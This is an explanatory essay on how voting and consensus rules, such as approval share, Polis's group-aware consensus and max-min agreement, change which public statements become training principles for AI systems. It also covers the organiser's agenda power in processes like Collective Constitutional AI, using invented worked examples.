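# How the choice of a voting or consensus rule shapes which public values reach AI systems

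## How do statements from the public become principles for an AI system?

Public input into AI means asking ordinary people, not only a developer's own staff, how an AI system should behave. In one form, participants write short statements, such as "AI should be respectful", and vote on each other's. The organiser (the company, institute or agency that runs the process) then applies an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for turning the votes into a ranking or a selected set of statements. The organiser turns some of the statements into written principles, and a developer trains a model on them. Different aggregation rules can produce different principles from the same votes.

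### What the principles are for

Chatbot developers write documents that set out how their models ought to behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Model Spec that "defines how we want our AI models to behave" (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). Outsiders can read these documents to learn what a developer intends, and the developer also uses them in training.

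*Constitutional AI*, a paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, introduced the training method that put such lists of principles to practical use. Developers had been teaching models to avoid harmful answers by paying people to compare answers, typically tens of thousands of times. Constitutional AI has a model make most of these comparisons. In the first phase, the model being trained answers a request, criticises its answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, the model produces two answers to one request, and another model picks the one that better fits a single principle drawn at random from the list. The developer uses these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that score well.

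Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles at random for each of the 182,831 comparisons in the second phase, so each principle was used for about 11,000 of them. If an organiser fills such a list by public vote, a principle that won overwhelmingly is used about as often as one that barely made the list, and a statement that just missed is not used at all.

Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles themselves, in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. They also argued that a developer cannot avoid choosing some set of principles, even if it keeps them hidden. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, explains in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that if plain written sentences steer a model, members of the public can write them.

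In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which runs to 84 pages according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Anthropic says that its earlier version was a list of standalone principles, and that it now thinks a model also needs the reasons behind the behaviour. It still uses the constitution to rank possible answers, and also to generate training data. Outside experts and earlier Claude models gave feedback on the draft. If the public voted for a statement, somebody would have to work it into the constitution's argument rather than add it to a list.

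Models do not always follow the principles written for them. OpenAI tested six of its models against its Model Spec and found overall compliance between 72% (GPT-4o) and 89% (GPT-5 Thinking).

### Wiki surveys and Polis

In an ordinary opinion poll, researchers write the answers in advance, and people tend to choose among them. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, cite an experiment on what people value in a job. When the question listed five answers, almost everyone picked one of them, but when it listed none, nearly 60% gave an answer outside those five. Salganik and Levy proposed the wiki survey, modeled on Wikipedia, as a remedy. Respondents can contribute as much or as little as they want and add items for later respondents to judge, and the survey uses the answers so far to choose what to show next. When the New York City Mayor's Office ran one on making the city greener, it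 started with 25 ideas of its own, and residents contributed 464 more.

Salganik and Levy's software shows people two ideas at a time and asks which is better. Anthropic's experiment with public input used Polis, which shows one statement at a time. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on each statement and can submit their own for others to vote on, but they can't reply to each other. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), some of whom built the software, say in *Polis* that the lack of reply threads makes it harder for individuals to drag a conversation off topic.

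Work on Polis began in 2012. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation methods, its designers were responding to the 2009–2010 protests in Iran and to Occupy Wall Street in 2011. Its best-known use is in Taiwan, where civic technologists used it in vTaiwan, a process for drafting regulation with the public. A conversation there about whether Uber should be legal drew nearly 2,000 people. They split into camps for and against Uber, but both camps wanted liability insurance for drivers. Small and colleagues also list activists, academics, think tanks, journalists and other governments among the users of Polis, and *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) counts thousands of conversations with ties to policy-making.

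Polis stores the votes in a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty because people stop voting when they have had enough, and early participants don't see statements submitted after they leave. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. A full table would have held about 275,000 votes, so participants filled at most about one cell in seven.

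An empty cell means that the participant never judged the statement, so it differs from a pass. To sort participants into opinion groups (sets of people who vote alike), Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that the statement received. It also drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes. Small and colleagues call their handling of missing votes somewhat ad hoc. Whatever rule an organiser applies afterwards, a statement's score is an estimate based on the people who happened to see it.

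### The path of one statement

Suppose a participant wants to submit the statement "The AI should tell me when it is guessing." This example is invented, but the steps that follow come from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from the American public.

The organiser decides whom to recruit before anyone writes a statement. Huang and colleagues sought a sample that matched US adults by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted junk submissions. The filter excluded people who had never heard of chatbots, and who might mistake a chatbot's guess for a fact.

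The organiser also writes the seed statements, which give the first participants something to vote on. In this case there were 21, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. One was "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity." Our participant may read it and conclude that her point is already there, or realise that she wants something else, an AI that guesses but says when it is guessing. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, since participants' own statements eventually far outnumbered them. That is plausible, though Small and colleagues observe that statements submitted early in a Polis conversation get more votes than later ones.

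If she submits it, a moderator, who works for the organiser, decides whether others will vote on it. Polis can hold each statement until a moderator approves it, or show it to voters at once and let the moderator remove it later. Huang and colleagues cut 1,127 submissions to 275 statements by removing duplicates, abuse, and anything nonsensical, irrelevant or too garbled to follow. Not all of these decisions were easy. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that the model has no means of reporting anything. A strict moderator could reject the statement about guessing as a duplicate of the seed about confidence, although the two require different behaviour.

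The participants do the voting, but the software selects which statements each of them sees. It shows a statement more often if it is new, if many people have agreed with it and few have passed, or if votes on it help to tell the opinion groups apart. For example, 140 of 1,000 participants might see the statement about guessing, and 112 of those 140 might agree with it.

The organiser then chooses how to score those votes. The simplest score is the approval share, the fraction of all voters on a statement who agree with it, which here is 80%. But suppose the 140 voters fall into two opinion groups, and 92 of the 100 people in the larger group agree but only 20 of the 40 in the smaller. Given the same votes, a rule that rewards agreement in every group would rank the statement lower because of the 50% agreement in the smaller group, perhaps below a blander one that 75% of each group accepts.

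The organiser decides where to cut off the ranking. Huang and colleagues took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95. The statement about guessing would be kept if it added the 90th idea, but would play no part in training if it added the 100th, despite its 112 votes in favour.

Next, the organiser's staff merge statements that make the same point. If "The AI should say how sure it is" was also selected, they might combine the two into "The AI should tell users when it is guessing and how sure it is", a sentence nobody voted on. But leaving both in would give the same idea two chances in every random draw. In the experiment, three people merged the statements independently and settled their differences by consensus.

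The staff also reword each statement, because the training method needs an instruction for comparing two answers. Our example becomes "Choose the response that most clearly tells the user when it is guessing and how sure it is." The participant asked for the AI to do this, but the principle only favours whichever of two answers does it more, even if both do it badly.

In training, the developer sets up pairs of answers, and a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits the principle. The model may interpret "guessing" more narrowly than the participant did. Principles may also conflict, as when admitting uncertainty makes an answer longer but another principle on the list is to answer concisely. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently of the others and left such trade-offs to the model.

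### Why the scoring and the cut-off deserve separate attention

Participants write most of the statements and vote on them. The organiser controls nearly every other step, and any of its choices can change the result. Most of these choices affect one statement or principle at a time, such as when a moderator rejects a statement or someone merges statements badly. If the organiser publishes its data, critics can point to the specific case and dispute it. But changing the scoring rule can reorder the whole list, and changing the cut-off can add or remove dozens of statements at once without anyone having looked at any of them.

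Recruitment also affects every statement, but the organiser can check its sample against the census. There is no similar benchmark for scores and cut-offs. Huang and colleagues concede that there was no "true" reference point for their threshold.

Participants also cannot easily object to these choices, because they seldom see them. The instructions in Anthropic's experiment said that people were voting on rules the researchers would use to instruct a chatbot, but did not explain how the researchers would rank the rules or how many they would keep. A participant could therefore know what she had agreed to without knowing what it would take for her view to count. Small and colleagues write that Polis should shift the power to set the agenda from organisers to participants. Letting participants write the statements shifts some of that power, but the organiser keeps some by choosing the scoring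 rule and the cut-off.

If the votes stay the same, how much does the result depend on the choice of rule? If an organiser favours statements on which different groups agree, as Anthropic did in its experiment, does that leave out values that matter a great deal to a few people, or values on which large groups disagree?

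## How do the main rules rank the same votes?

In this invented example, 1,000 people vote on five statements about a chatbot. They fall into two opinion groups. The 700 people in group A want a permissive chatbot, and the 300 in group B want a more careful one. For now, everyone votes either agree or disagree on every statement.

| | Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The AI should say when it is unsure. | 90% | 90% |
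| S2 | The AI should answer every lawful question, however offensive. | 95% | 20% |
| S3 | The AI should keep its answers short. | 65% | 65% |
| S4 | The AI should refuse to joke about religion. | 30% | 95% |
| S5 | The AI should discuss politics if the user asks. | 85% | 55% |

### Approval share and support thresholds

The simplest rule ignores the groups:

approval share = people who agree ÷ people who voted on the statement

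S2 gets 665 votes from A and 60 from B, so its approval share is 72.5%. Every vote counts the same, whichever group it comes from. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) call ranking by the number of approvals utilitarian in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, a study of how platforms choose which comments to highlight. Filling a list from the top of that ranking gives the largest possible total of approvals.

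The number of approvals and the approval share give the same order only if every statement has the same number of voters, which is usually not the case in a Polis conversation. The earlier statement about guessing has 112 supporters among 140 voters, or 80%. A statement with 200 supporters among 400 voters, or 50%, would rank above it by number of approvals but below it by share.

A simple majority rule keeps any statement that more than half of the voters agree with. S4 has 495 votes, six too few. An organiser can also set a higher threshold. newDemocracy (2020), an Australian organisation that facilitates group decisions, first looks for recommendations that everyone can at least "live with". If there are none, it looks for recommendations that at least 80% of participants support. It avoids narrow majorities like the one that decided Brexit. In the example, only S1 passes an 80% threshold.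 At 75%, S5 also passes, and at 70%, S2 does too.

A higher threshold gives minorities some protection, depending on their size. If all of A supports a statement and all of B opposes it, the approval share is 70%, and an 80% threshold blocks it. A minority of 150 people could not block a statement that the other 850 support, because its approval share would be 85%. In general, a united minority can block a statement by itself only if its share of the voters is larger than 100% minus the threshold. A statement can also reach 80% without a majority in B, because if everyone in A agrees, the support of a third of B is enough.

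### Group-aware consensus

Polis scores each group separately and multiplies the results. Small and colleagues first estimate how likely a member of group g is to agree with statement s:

P(agree | g, s) = (1 + agree votes in g) ÷ (2 + all votes in g)

Group-aware consensus (GAC) is the product of these estimates over all the groups. With two groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

Without the added 1 and 2, S2 scores 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. This score can be read as the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, would both agree with the statement. For S1 that chance is 81%.

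Small and colleagues want the score to protect against a tyranny of the majority. According to *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, the score tends to favour an option with 70–80% support in every group over one that a couple of large groups push through. A statement with 75% support in both groups has nearly the same approval share as S2, but its GAC is 0.56, about three times S2's.

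The added 1 and 2 correct for small samples. If nobody in a group has voted on a statement, the estimate for that group is one half. In large groups the correction hardly matters, and S1 only goes from 0.81 to 0.807. But if only ten people in each group had seen S1, and nine of each ten had agreed, the estimate would be 10/12 for each group and the score 0.69. This caution about thin evidence is reasonable, but it puts popular statements that arrive late at a disadvantage, because they collect fewer votes. The correction also helps unpopular statements that few people have seen. If none of ten voters in a group agree, the estimate for that group is 1/12 rather than zero.

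### Max-min agreement and a softer version

The other common bridging rule looks only at the group that likes the statement least:

max-min agreement(s) = the lowest agreement rate in any group

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used this rule to draft guidelines for AI assistants. They ran their process on Remesh, a platform where people answer open questions and vote on each other's answers. They liken the rule to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging an arrangement by how it treats the worst off, with groups in place of individuals. S2 scores 0.20 because 20% of B agree with it. The score would be the same if support in A fell from 95% to 30%.

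Konya and colleagues admit that this is a narrow notion of consensus, because it ignores the size of the groups and the least agreeable one settles the score. They used it in their own runs, but they also propose a softer version, a weighted average of the groups' agreement rates:

score(s) = sum of (weight × agreement rate) ÷ sum of weights

weight of group g = e^(α × (lowest rate − rate in g)) × (population share of g)^β

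The organiser chooses α and β. A larger α gives more weight to the groups that agree least, and a larger β gives more weight to large groups. With α = 0 and β = 1, the formula gives the approval share. As α grows, the score approaches the minimum.

For values in between, the order can depend on which value is chosen. When β = 0, so that group size doesn't count, S5 scores 0.656 at α = 2 and ranks just above S3, which scores 0.65. At α = 5, S5 drops to 0.60 and ranks below S3. The two change places at an α of about 2.3. It is hard to see how the votes could determine the right α, and Konya and colleagues regard the choice of measure as an open question whose answer may depend on the situation.

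### Three rules, three orders

The table gives each statement's score and its rank under each rule. It leaves out the small-sample correction, which would not change the order here.

| | Approval share | GAC | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (say when unsure) | 90% (1st) | 0.81 (1st) | 0.90 (1st) |
| S2 (answer every lawful question) | 72.5% (3rd) | 0.19 (5th) | 0.20 (5th) |
| S3 (short answers) | 65% (4th) | 0.42 (3rd) | 0.65 (2nd) |
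| S4 (no jokes about religion) | 49.5% (5th) | 0.29 (4th) | 0.30 (4th) |
| S5 (discuss politics) | 76% (2nd) | 0.47 (2nd) | 0.55 (3rd) |

S1 comes first everywhere. If people already agree across groups, the organiser's choice of rule matters little.

Now suppose the organiser has room for three principles. Approval share selects S1, S5 and S2, while both bridging rules select S1, S5 and S3. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the same 1,000 votes produce a principle that the chatbot should answer offensive questions (S2) or one that it should keep its answers short (S3). Choosing S3 over S2 reduces total approvals by 75, because A loses 210 and B gains 135. Moving from the approval list to the bridging list raises the number of statements the average member of B agrees with from 1.65 to 2.1 and lowers it for the average member of A from 2.7 to 2.4. Whether the bridging list is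 better depends on how much weight a gain for B deserves when it means a loss for A, which can't be determined from the votes.

When only two principles can be chosen, the bridging rules' selections differ: GAC selects S1 and S5, while max-min agreement selects S1 and S3. Under GAC, strong support in one group can make up for modest support in another, so S5 would stay ahead of S3 even if S5's support in B dropped from 55% to 50%. Under max-min agreement, support in A cannot make up for weaker support in B.

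Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, point out a less obvious difference, using groups in the same 70:30 proportion. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people support a statement. Max-min agreement is highest if the supporters are spread evenly, with 60% of each group in favour, but this gives a GAC of only 0.36. GAC is highest, at 0.43, when 300 supporters come from each group, which means all of B but only 43% of A. This is because GAC depends on how many pairs of supporters can be formed with one person from each group. Having 300 on each side gives 90,000 pairs, against 75,600 with an even spread. GAC can therefore give a higher score to a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support.

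S4 is B's favourite statement, but most of A does not agree with it. It ranks last on approval share and fourth under both bridging rules, so it misses a three-statement list whichever rule the organiser picks. It overtakes S2 under the bridging rules, but only because 30% of A agree with S4 while 20% of B agree with S2. In this example, the bridging rules let the minority, B, keep A's favourite, which B dislikes, off the list, but they also let A block B's favourite.

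### The size and number of groups

GAC and max-min agreement use the percentage of each group that agrees, not the group's size. If B shrinks from 300 people to 30 and all the percentages stay the same, S2 has 671 supporters among 730 voters, an approval share of 92%. Its GAC is still 0.19 and its max-min agreement still 0.20, because 24 of the 30 people in B disagree. The Computational Democracy Project says that a single small group united against a statement can, by design, keep its score low even if every other group backs it unanimously.

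In the original example, with 300 people in B, one more supporter of S2 in B raises S2's GAC about eleven times as much as one more in A. Under max-min agreement, an extra supporter in A does not change S2's score.

An organiser should sometimes want a rule that ignores group size. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*, expected unequal numbers from each side but wanted every side to have equitable influence. In talks like these, turnout is a poor guide to how much a side's consent matters. In a representative sample of the public, however, a group's size indicates how many people hold a view, so a rule that ignores it needs some other justification.

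GAC also depends on the number of groups. If 80% of every group agree with a statement, its GAC is 0.64 with two groups, 0.51 with three and 0.41 with four. The score falls even though support is the same, because each extra group multiplies it by another 0.8. Polis can form two to five groups, depending on the votes, so a GAC of 0.6 may indicate more agreement in one conversation than in another. An organiser who reuses a cut-off from an earlier project may set a much stricter test without meaning to.

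Adding groups can also change the order. Suppose someone splits B into two groups of 150 that vote exactly alike. GAC now multiplies by B's agreement rate twice:

| | GAC with A and B | GAC with B split in two |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| S2 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| S3 | 0.42 | 0.275 |
| S4 | 0.29 | 0.271 |
| S5 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

S5 falls from second place to fourth and S4 rises to third, so B's demand enters the three-statement list although no one has changed a vote. A clustering algorithm is unlikely to split people who vote identically, but an organiser who defines groups by age or gender could easily split them.

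Max-min agreement doesn't change in this case, because the lowest rate is the same. It has a different weakness. When there are many groups, the lowest estimated rate tends to be too low. If ten groups all agree with a statement at a true rate of 80%, and 20 people from each vote on it, the lowest of the ten observed rates will typically be around 65%. Konya and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in their work with peacebuilders. When they compared many demographic groups, one low estimate, possibly a wrong one, could exclude a statement that bridged the main divide. They therefore added a second set of statements, chosen with a method borrowed from Community Notes, the user-written fact-checks on X.

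### Pass votes and missing votes

So far everyone has voted agree or disagree. When some people pass instead, Small and colleagues' formula still divides by all the votes in the group, including passes, so a pass lowers the GAC score as much as a disagree vote.

Suppose that few people object to short answers (S3) but many have no view on them, so that in both groups 65% agree, 30% pass and 5% disagree. If the organiser counts passes in the total, S3 has a GAC of 0.42. If the organiser drops them, 65 of every 70 remaining voters agree, and GAC rises to 0.86. S3 would then overtake S1, provided that the 10% who didn't agree with S1 had all voted against it.

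Either treatment of passes is defensible. Someone who passes has not endorsed the statement, and an organiser who claims public support for a principle should be able to show actual agreement. But people may also pass because a statement is unfamiliar, badly worded, or about something that never affects them. Counting passes against a statement therefore disadvantages specialised ones, such as a rule about screen readers that matters a great deal to blind users. If the organiser drops passes instead, a statement that most people did not understand can win on the votes of the few who did.

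Other tools use different rules. The *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* from Jigsaw, a Google unit, describes software that identifies "common ground" with statistics that combine agree, disagree and pass counts. The vote matrix in the Remesh process with peacebuilders contained only agreement and disagreement, and a model predicted the votes that people had not cast. This avoids having to decide how to count passes and blanks, but it makes much of each score a prediction.

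The choice of denominator also matters when people have seen only some of the statements. Revel and colleagues define max-min agreement using the number of people in a group who approve of an item, divided by everyone in the group. Polis divides by those who voted on the item. If 50 of the 300 people in B see S1 and 45 of them agree, the agreement rate in B is 90% by the Polis method and 15% by the whole-group method. Dividing by the whole group makes sense if everyone has had the chance to judge every item. If they haven't, as in Anthropic's experiment, the result mostly reflects how often the software showed each statement.

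### A fixed score or a fixed number of places

An organiser can keep every statement above a certain score, or keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring statements. The peacebuilding process used a minimum score for its max-min list. Revel and colleagues select a fixed number of comments.

With a fixed cut-off score, whether a statement is kept depends only on its own votes, as long as the groups stay the same. But the organiser doesn't know in advance how many statements will be kept. The same cut-off can also be much stricter under one rule than under another. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps S1, S2, S3 and S5 under approval share, S1, S3 and S5 under max-min agreement, and only S1 under GAC. A statement with equal support in two groups needs 71% in each to reach a GAC of 0.5.

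When a list has a fixed number of places, all of them are filled, and whether a statement gets in depends on how the others score. S3 is on the three-statement GAC list because S2 and S4 scored lower, and it would lose its place if someone submitted a new statement with 70% support in both groups. If participants had only S2 and S4 to vote on, a two-place list would include both, however low their scores. The chatbot would then have one principle requiring it to answer every lawful question and another requiring it to refuse jokes about religion.

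Duplicates also do more damage when the list has a fixed length. Three rewordings of S1 could fill a three-statement list and push out everything else, but with a fixed score cutoff they would displace nothing. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by counting distinct ideas, and that count determined the score at which their list ended, a GAC of 0.723.

They also mention an option with no cut-off, in which the developer would keep every statement and use those with higher scores more often in training. If the developer used the five statements in proportion to their GAC, S1 would be used 37% of the time, S5 21%, S3 19%, S4 13% and S2 9%. S4, which is on none of the three-statement lists in the two-group example, would then have some influence on the model. But so would S2, and the model would sometimes learn from one and sometimes from the other.

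## When does choosing the rule amount to agenda power?

In the five-statement example, the same votes could produce a chatbot that answers offensive questions or one that keeps its answers short, depending on which rule the organiser chooses. Political scientists call this agenda power, the ability to affect an outcome by deciding which options others consider and by what procedure, rather than by voting.

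### Power without a vote

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, criticized researchers who studied power in American communities for looking only at decisions. If a town council votes on ten proposals, a researcher can record who won each vote but can't tell from that record why an eleventh proposal never came up. They used "nondecision-making" to mean confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A moderator who rejects every statement on an awkward topic is an obvious example. A scoring rule can have a similar effect if participants can vote on contested statements but the rule gives those statements almost no chance of becoming principles.

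William Riker, an American political scientist, invented the word "heresthetic" for the art of arranging the alternatives among which other people choose. Someone who practises it can control the agenda, or bring in a new issue that splits a majority, without needing to change anyone's mind. Riker's *The Art of Political Manipulation* collects cases ranging from Pliny the Younger to the American Constitutional Convention.

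### Control over the order of votes

The best-known theoretical result is about a chair who decides what a group votes on next. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) treats policies as points in a space. For a chatbot, one axis might be how cautious it is and another how long its answers are. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The chair repeatedly proposes an alternative to the current policy, and the group keeps whichever the majority prefers. With two or more axes, a majority almost always prefers some alternative to any given policy. McKelvey showed that the chair can then find a series of votes leading from any policy to any other, however extreme.

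McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to many more kinds of preferences. The chair can even lead the group to an option that every member likes less than some alternative. This small invented case, with three members and four drafts of a principle, shows how:

| | 1st choice | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | W | Z | Y | X |
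| Member 2 | X | W | Z | Y |
| Member 3 | Y | X | W | Z |

The group starts with draft W. The chair proposes X, which wins 2–1. Y then beats X 2–1, and Z beats Y 2–1. If the chair closes the meeting there, the group has adopted Z, although all three members prefer W to Z.

A chair can rarely do this in practice. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list the theorem's assumptions. There must be no option that beats all the others. The chair must know everyone's preferences and control the order and number of votes. Voters must always choose the option they prefer, even if only slightly, and never look ahead or make deals.

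The three members could avoid Z by looking ahead. If member 3 knew the whole sequence, she would vote for X over Y in the second round despite preferring Y, because Y would then lose to Z, her last choice. X would win that round and beat Z. Feld and colleagues also note that parliamentary procedure in English-speaking countries normally puts the existing policy in the last vote, so a chair can obtain only an outcome that a majority prefers to that policy. Even a chair with every advantage may need an impractically long series of votes to move a group far from the centre of its members' views. The closer the group is to having an option that no other option beats, the longer the series has to be.

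Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, concluded that a person can, in some circumstances, control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know how wide that range of circumstances was. They had an opportunity to shape the agenda of a large flying club they belonged to, which was to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Members disagreed strongly about the few hundred possible fleets that remained after earlier discussions. Plott and Levine also ran experiments in which committees eliminated options in a series of votes, with conversation among members severely restricted.

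The restriction on conversation was an obvious weakness, since members who can talk to one another might notice how the agenda is influencing them. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) reports a follow-up experiment that allowed discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor. Polis users cannot reply to one another, so in this respect they are more like the members of the first committees.

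### Nine voters and three drafts

Choosing the voting rule can give a person power even where controlling the order of votes gives none. Suppose nine people have to choose one principle for how a chatbot should respond when a user describes symptoms. Under Draft A, the chatbot offers a diagnosis. Under Draft B, it lists possible causes and recommends seeing a doctor. Under Draft C, it declines and refers the user to a doctor.

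| Number of voters | 1st choice | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Under plurality, the draft with the most first choices wins, so A wins with four. In a run-off between the top two drafts, B drops out, its two supporters move to C, and C beats A 5–4. If the organiser instead compares the drafts in pairs, B wins because it beats A 5–4 and C 6–3.

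Each result has a reasonable defence. A has the most first choices, C wins a majority in the final round, and no majority prefers either of the others to B. But five of the nine people rank A last. An organiser who wanted a chatbot that diagnoses could still get one by choosing plurality and calling A the most popular draft.

If the chair could only set the order of the pairwise votes, B would always win, because it beats both other drafts. A chair who could also choose the question for the first vote could change the result. Suppose the group first votes on whether it wants a firm rule (A or C) or a compromise (B), and everyone votes for the side that contains their favourite. The firm rule wins 7–2, and C then beats A. The first question sounds neutral, but it eliminates the draft that would have beaten either of the others in a direct vote.

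*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives a similar example with seven voters, in which plurality and the Borda count produce different winners. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking. These examples apply when a group has to end up with one text, for instance if participants ranked rival wordings of a principle, or if a system drafted several statements of the group's view and had to select one. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does the latter using the Schulze method, a rule based on pairwise comparisons, which would select B here.

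### Separate votes on statements

In a Polis conversation, participants would vote on A, B and C separately, and the organiser could keep any number of them, from none to all three. The rankings alone wouldn't determine the result, because they don't show which drafts each person agrees with. If each of the nine people agreed only with their favourite, no draft would have a majority. If they each agreed with their top two, B would have nine votes, C five and A four, so B and C would both pass. The chatbot would then have contradictory principles, one to list possible causes and one to decline.

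The theorems about the order of votes don't carry over directly either, because one statement's result doesn't determine which statement people vote on next. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* studied committees that voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. If members simply vote for what benefits them, a chair gains nothing by controlling the order. In the laboratory, however, members traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals, so the order mattered. Polis gives participants no direct way to arrange such trades.

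The organiser of such a process has power through other choices. In the five-statement example, the scoring rule, the boundaries of the groups, the treatment of passes and the cut-off all changed which statements became principles. Voting on statements separately also gives the organiser another kind of influence, because the statements that pass may contradict one another. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call a version of this problem the discursive dilemma. It can arise even if every voter is consistent. In this invented case, 900 people vote on three statements:

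| | 300 who want full medical advice | 300 who want general information only | 300 who want no medical answers | Total agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should answer every medical question. | Agree | Agree | Disagree | 600 |
| If the AI answers a medical question, it should recommend a treatment. | Agree | Disagree | Agree | 600 |
| The AI should never recommend a treatment. | Disagree | Agree | Agree | 600 |

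The people in the last column think a vague answer is worse than none, so they want any answer to be specific. Nobody agrees with all three statements, but two thirds of the voters support each one. A chatbot that receives a medical question cannot comply with all three.

If the organiser's staff notice the contradiction and remove one statement, they choose the policy. If they remove the first, the chatbot gives no medical answers. If they remove the second, it gives only general information, and if they remove the third, it recommends treatments. Each policy fully matches the views of only a third of the voters. If the staff don't notice the contradiction, the policy depends on how the model handles it.

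A higher threshold helps prevent contradictions. A consistent person can agree with at most two of these three statements, so the three approval shares add up to at most 200% and can't all be above two thirds. In general, k jointly contradictory statements can't all have approval shares above (k − 1)/k, so an 80% threshold rules out contradictions among four or fewer statements. This guarantee holds only if the same people vote on all the statements. When most cells of the vote matrix are empty, two directly opposed statements may both pass because different people voted on them.

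### Is there a public will to distort?

Critics who argue that an organiser distorted what the public wanted, because a different rule would have produced different principles, are assuming that the public wanted something definite before anyone counted the votes.

Revel and Pénigaud deny this, writing that there is "no procedure-independent manifestation" of the collective will. One reason they give is that defensible rules can give different results from the same votes, as the nine-voter example shows. They also argue that the preferences people express depend on how they are asked. A secret vote protects people from pressure, while a public vote makes them answerable to others, so the two can give different results, and neither is obviously the true one. Philosophers also disagree about what a general will would be.

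Riker drew a harsher conclusion from similar material. According to *Can Populism Be Defended*, an article on Riker and his critic Gerry Mackie, Riker held that all electoral results are arbitrary. In a passage quoted in Ingham's *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (2013), he calls populism "empty" because voting reveals no popular will that a government could be obliged to carry out. If he is right, a constitution built from public votes has no better claim to represent the public than any other document.

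Riker's conclusion doesn't follow from the examples alone. In the five-statement case, S1 had 90% support in both groups and came first under all three rules, so its win would be hard to call an artefact of the rule. Some statements' results depend on the rule more than others, and an organiser can measure how much by running several rules on the same votes. Revel and Pénigaud take a middle position. They regard the output of these tools as a "reasonable representation" of the public, which responds to real changes in opinion but remains an interpretation and can be wrong. They argue that it can guide a group's thinking but should not bind it. Training a model on the selected principles goes further than guidance, because the principles then affect how the model treats everyone who uses it.

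If Revel and Pénigaud are right, a critic can't prove distortion by comparing the organiser's list with the public's real will, but she can still show that the organiser described the votes falsely. Revel and Pénigaud imagine one statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve, and another that 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve. Max-min agreement ranks the second statement higher. If the organiser then announced that both parties support it, the claim would be false, since most people in each party did not approve it. The critic can also show that a rule fails at its stated purpose, or that the organiser presented one of several defensible lists as the only one the votes allowed.

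### A test for hidden agenda power

Every rule influences the result somehow, so influence alone is too broad a test. An organiser has hidden agenda power over a set of principles if three things are true:

1. The organiser had a real choice of rule.
2. The choice changes which principles come out.
3. Participants could not see the choice or could not contest it.

The first condition fails if a law or a funder dictates the rule, though the lawmakers or funder may then have agenda power instead. An organiser who uses the software's default rule has a weaker excuse, because they chose the software and can usually export the votes and score them another way.

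Checking the second condition requires running other rules on the actual vote matrix, so the organiser must have kept the votes and be willing to share them. The comparison should include only rules the organiser could have defended for the same purpose. Otherwise the condition would always be met, because a sufficiently odd rule can overturn any result.

The third condition has two parts because people can see a rule without being able to contest it. A technical appendix published after training lets outsiders criticise the rule, but too late for participants to affect the result. If the rule is announced before voting but nobody will hear objections, participants can only accept it or leave.

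Bachrach and Baratz's definitions help to explain why it matters whether participants can see the rule. They reserve "power" for cases in which one person knows what another wants and complies for fear of a penalty, but could have refused. They class manipulation as a form of force because its target has no choice about what happens. "Agenda power" is a looser and more common term, but by these strict definitions an organiser who applies an undisclosed rule is manipulating participants rather than exercising power over them, because they cannot refuse a rule they don't know about. If they know the rule, they can argue against it or refuse to take part.

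Suppose an organiser puts the three medical drafts to the nine voters and uses a run-off without telling them how their votes will be counted. All three conditions hold, and C wins. If the organiser had proposed the run-off beforehand and given them a chance to reject it, C might still have won. The organiser would still have influenced the result, but openly.

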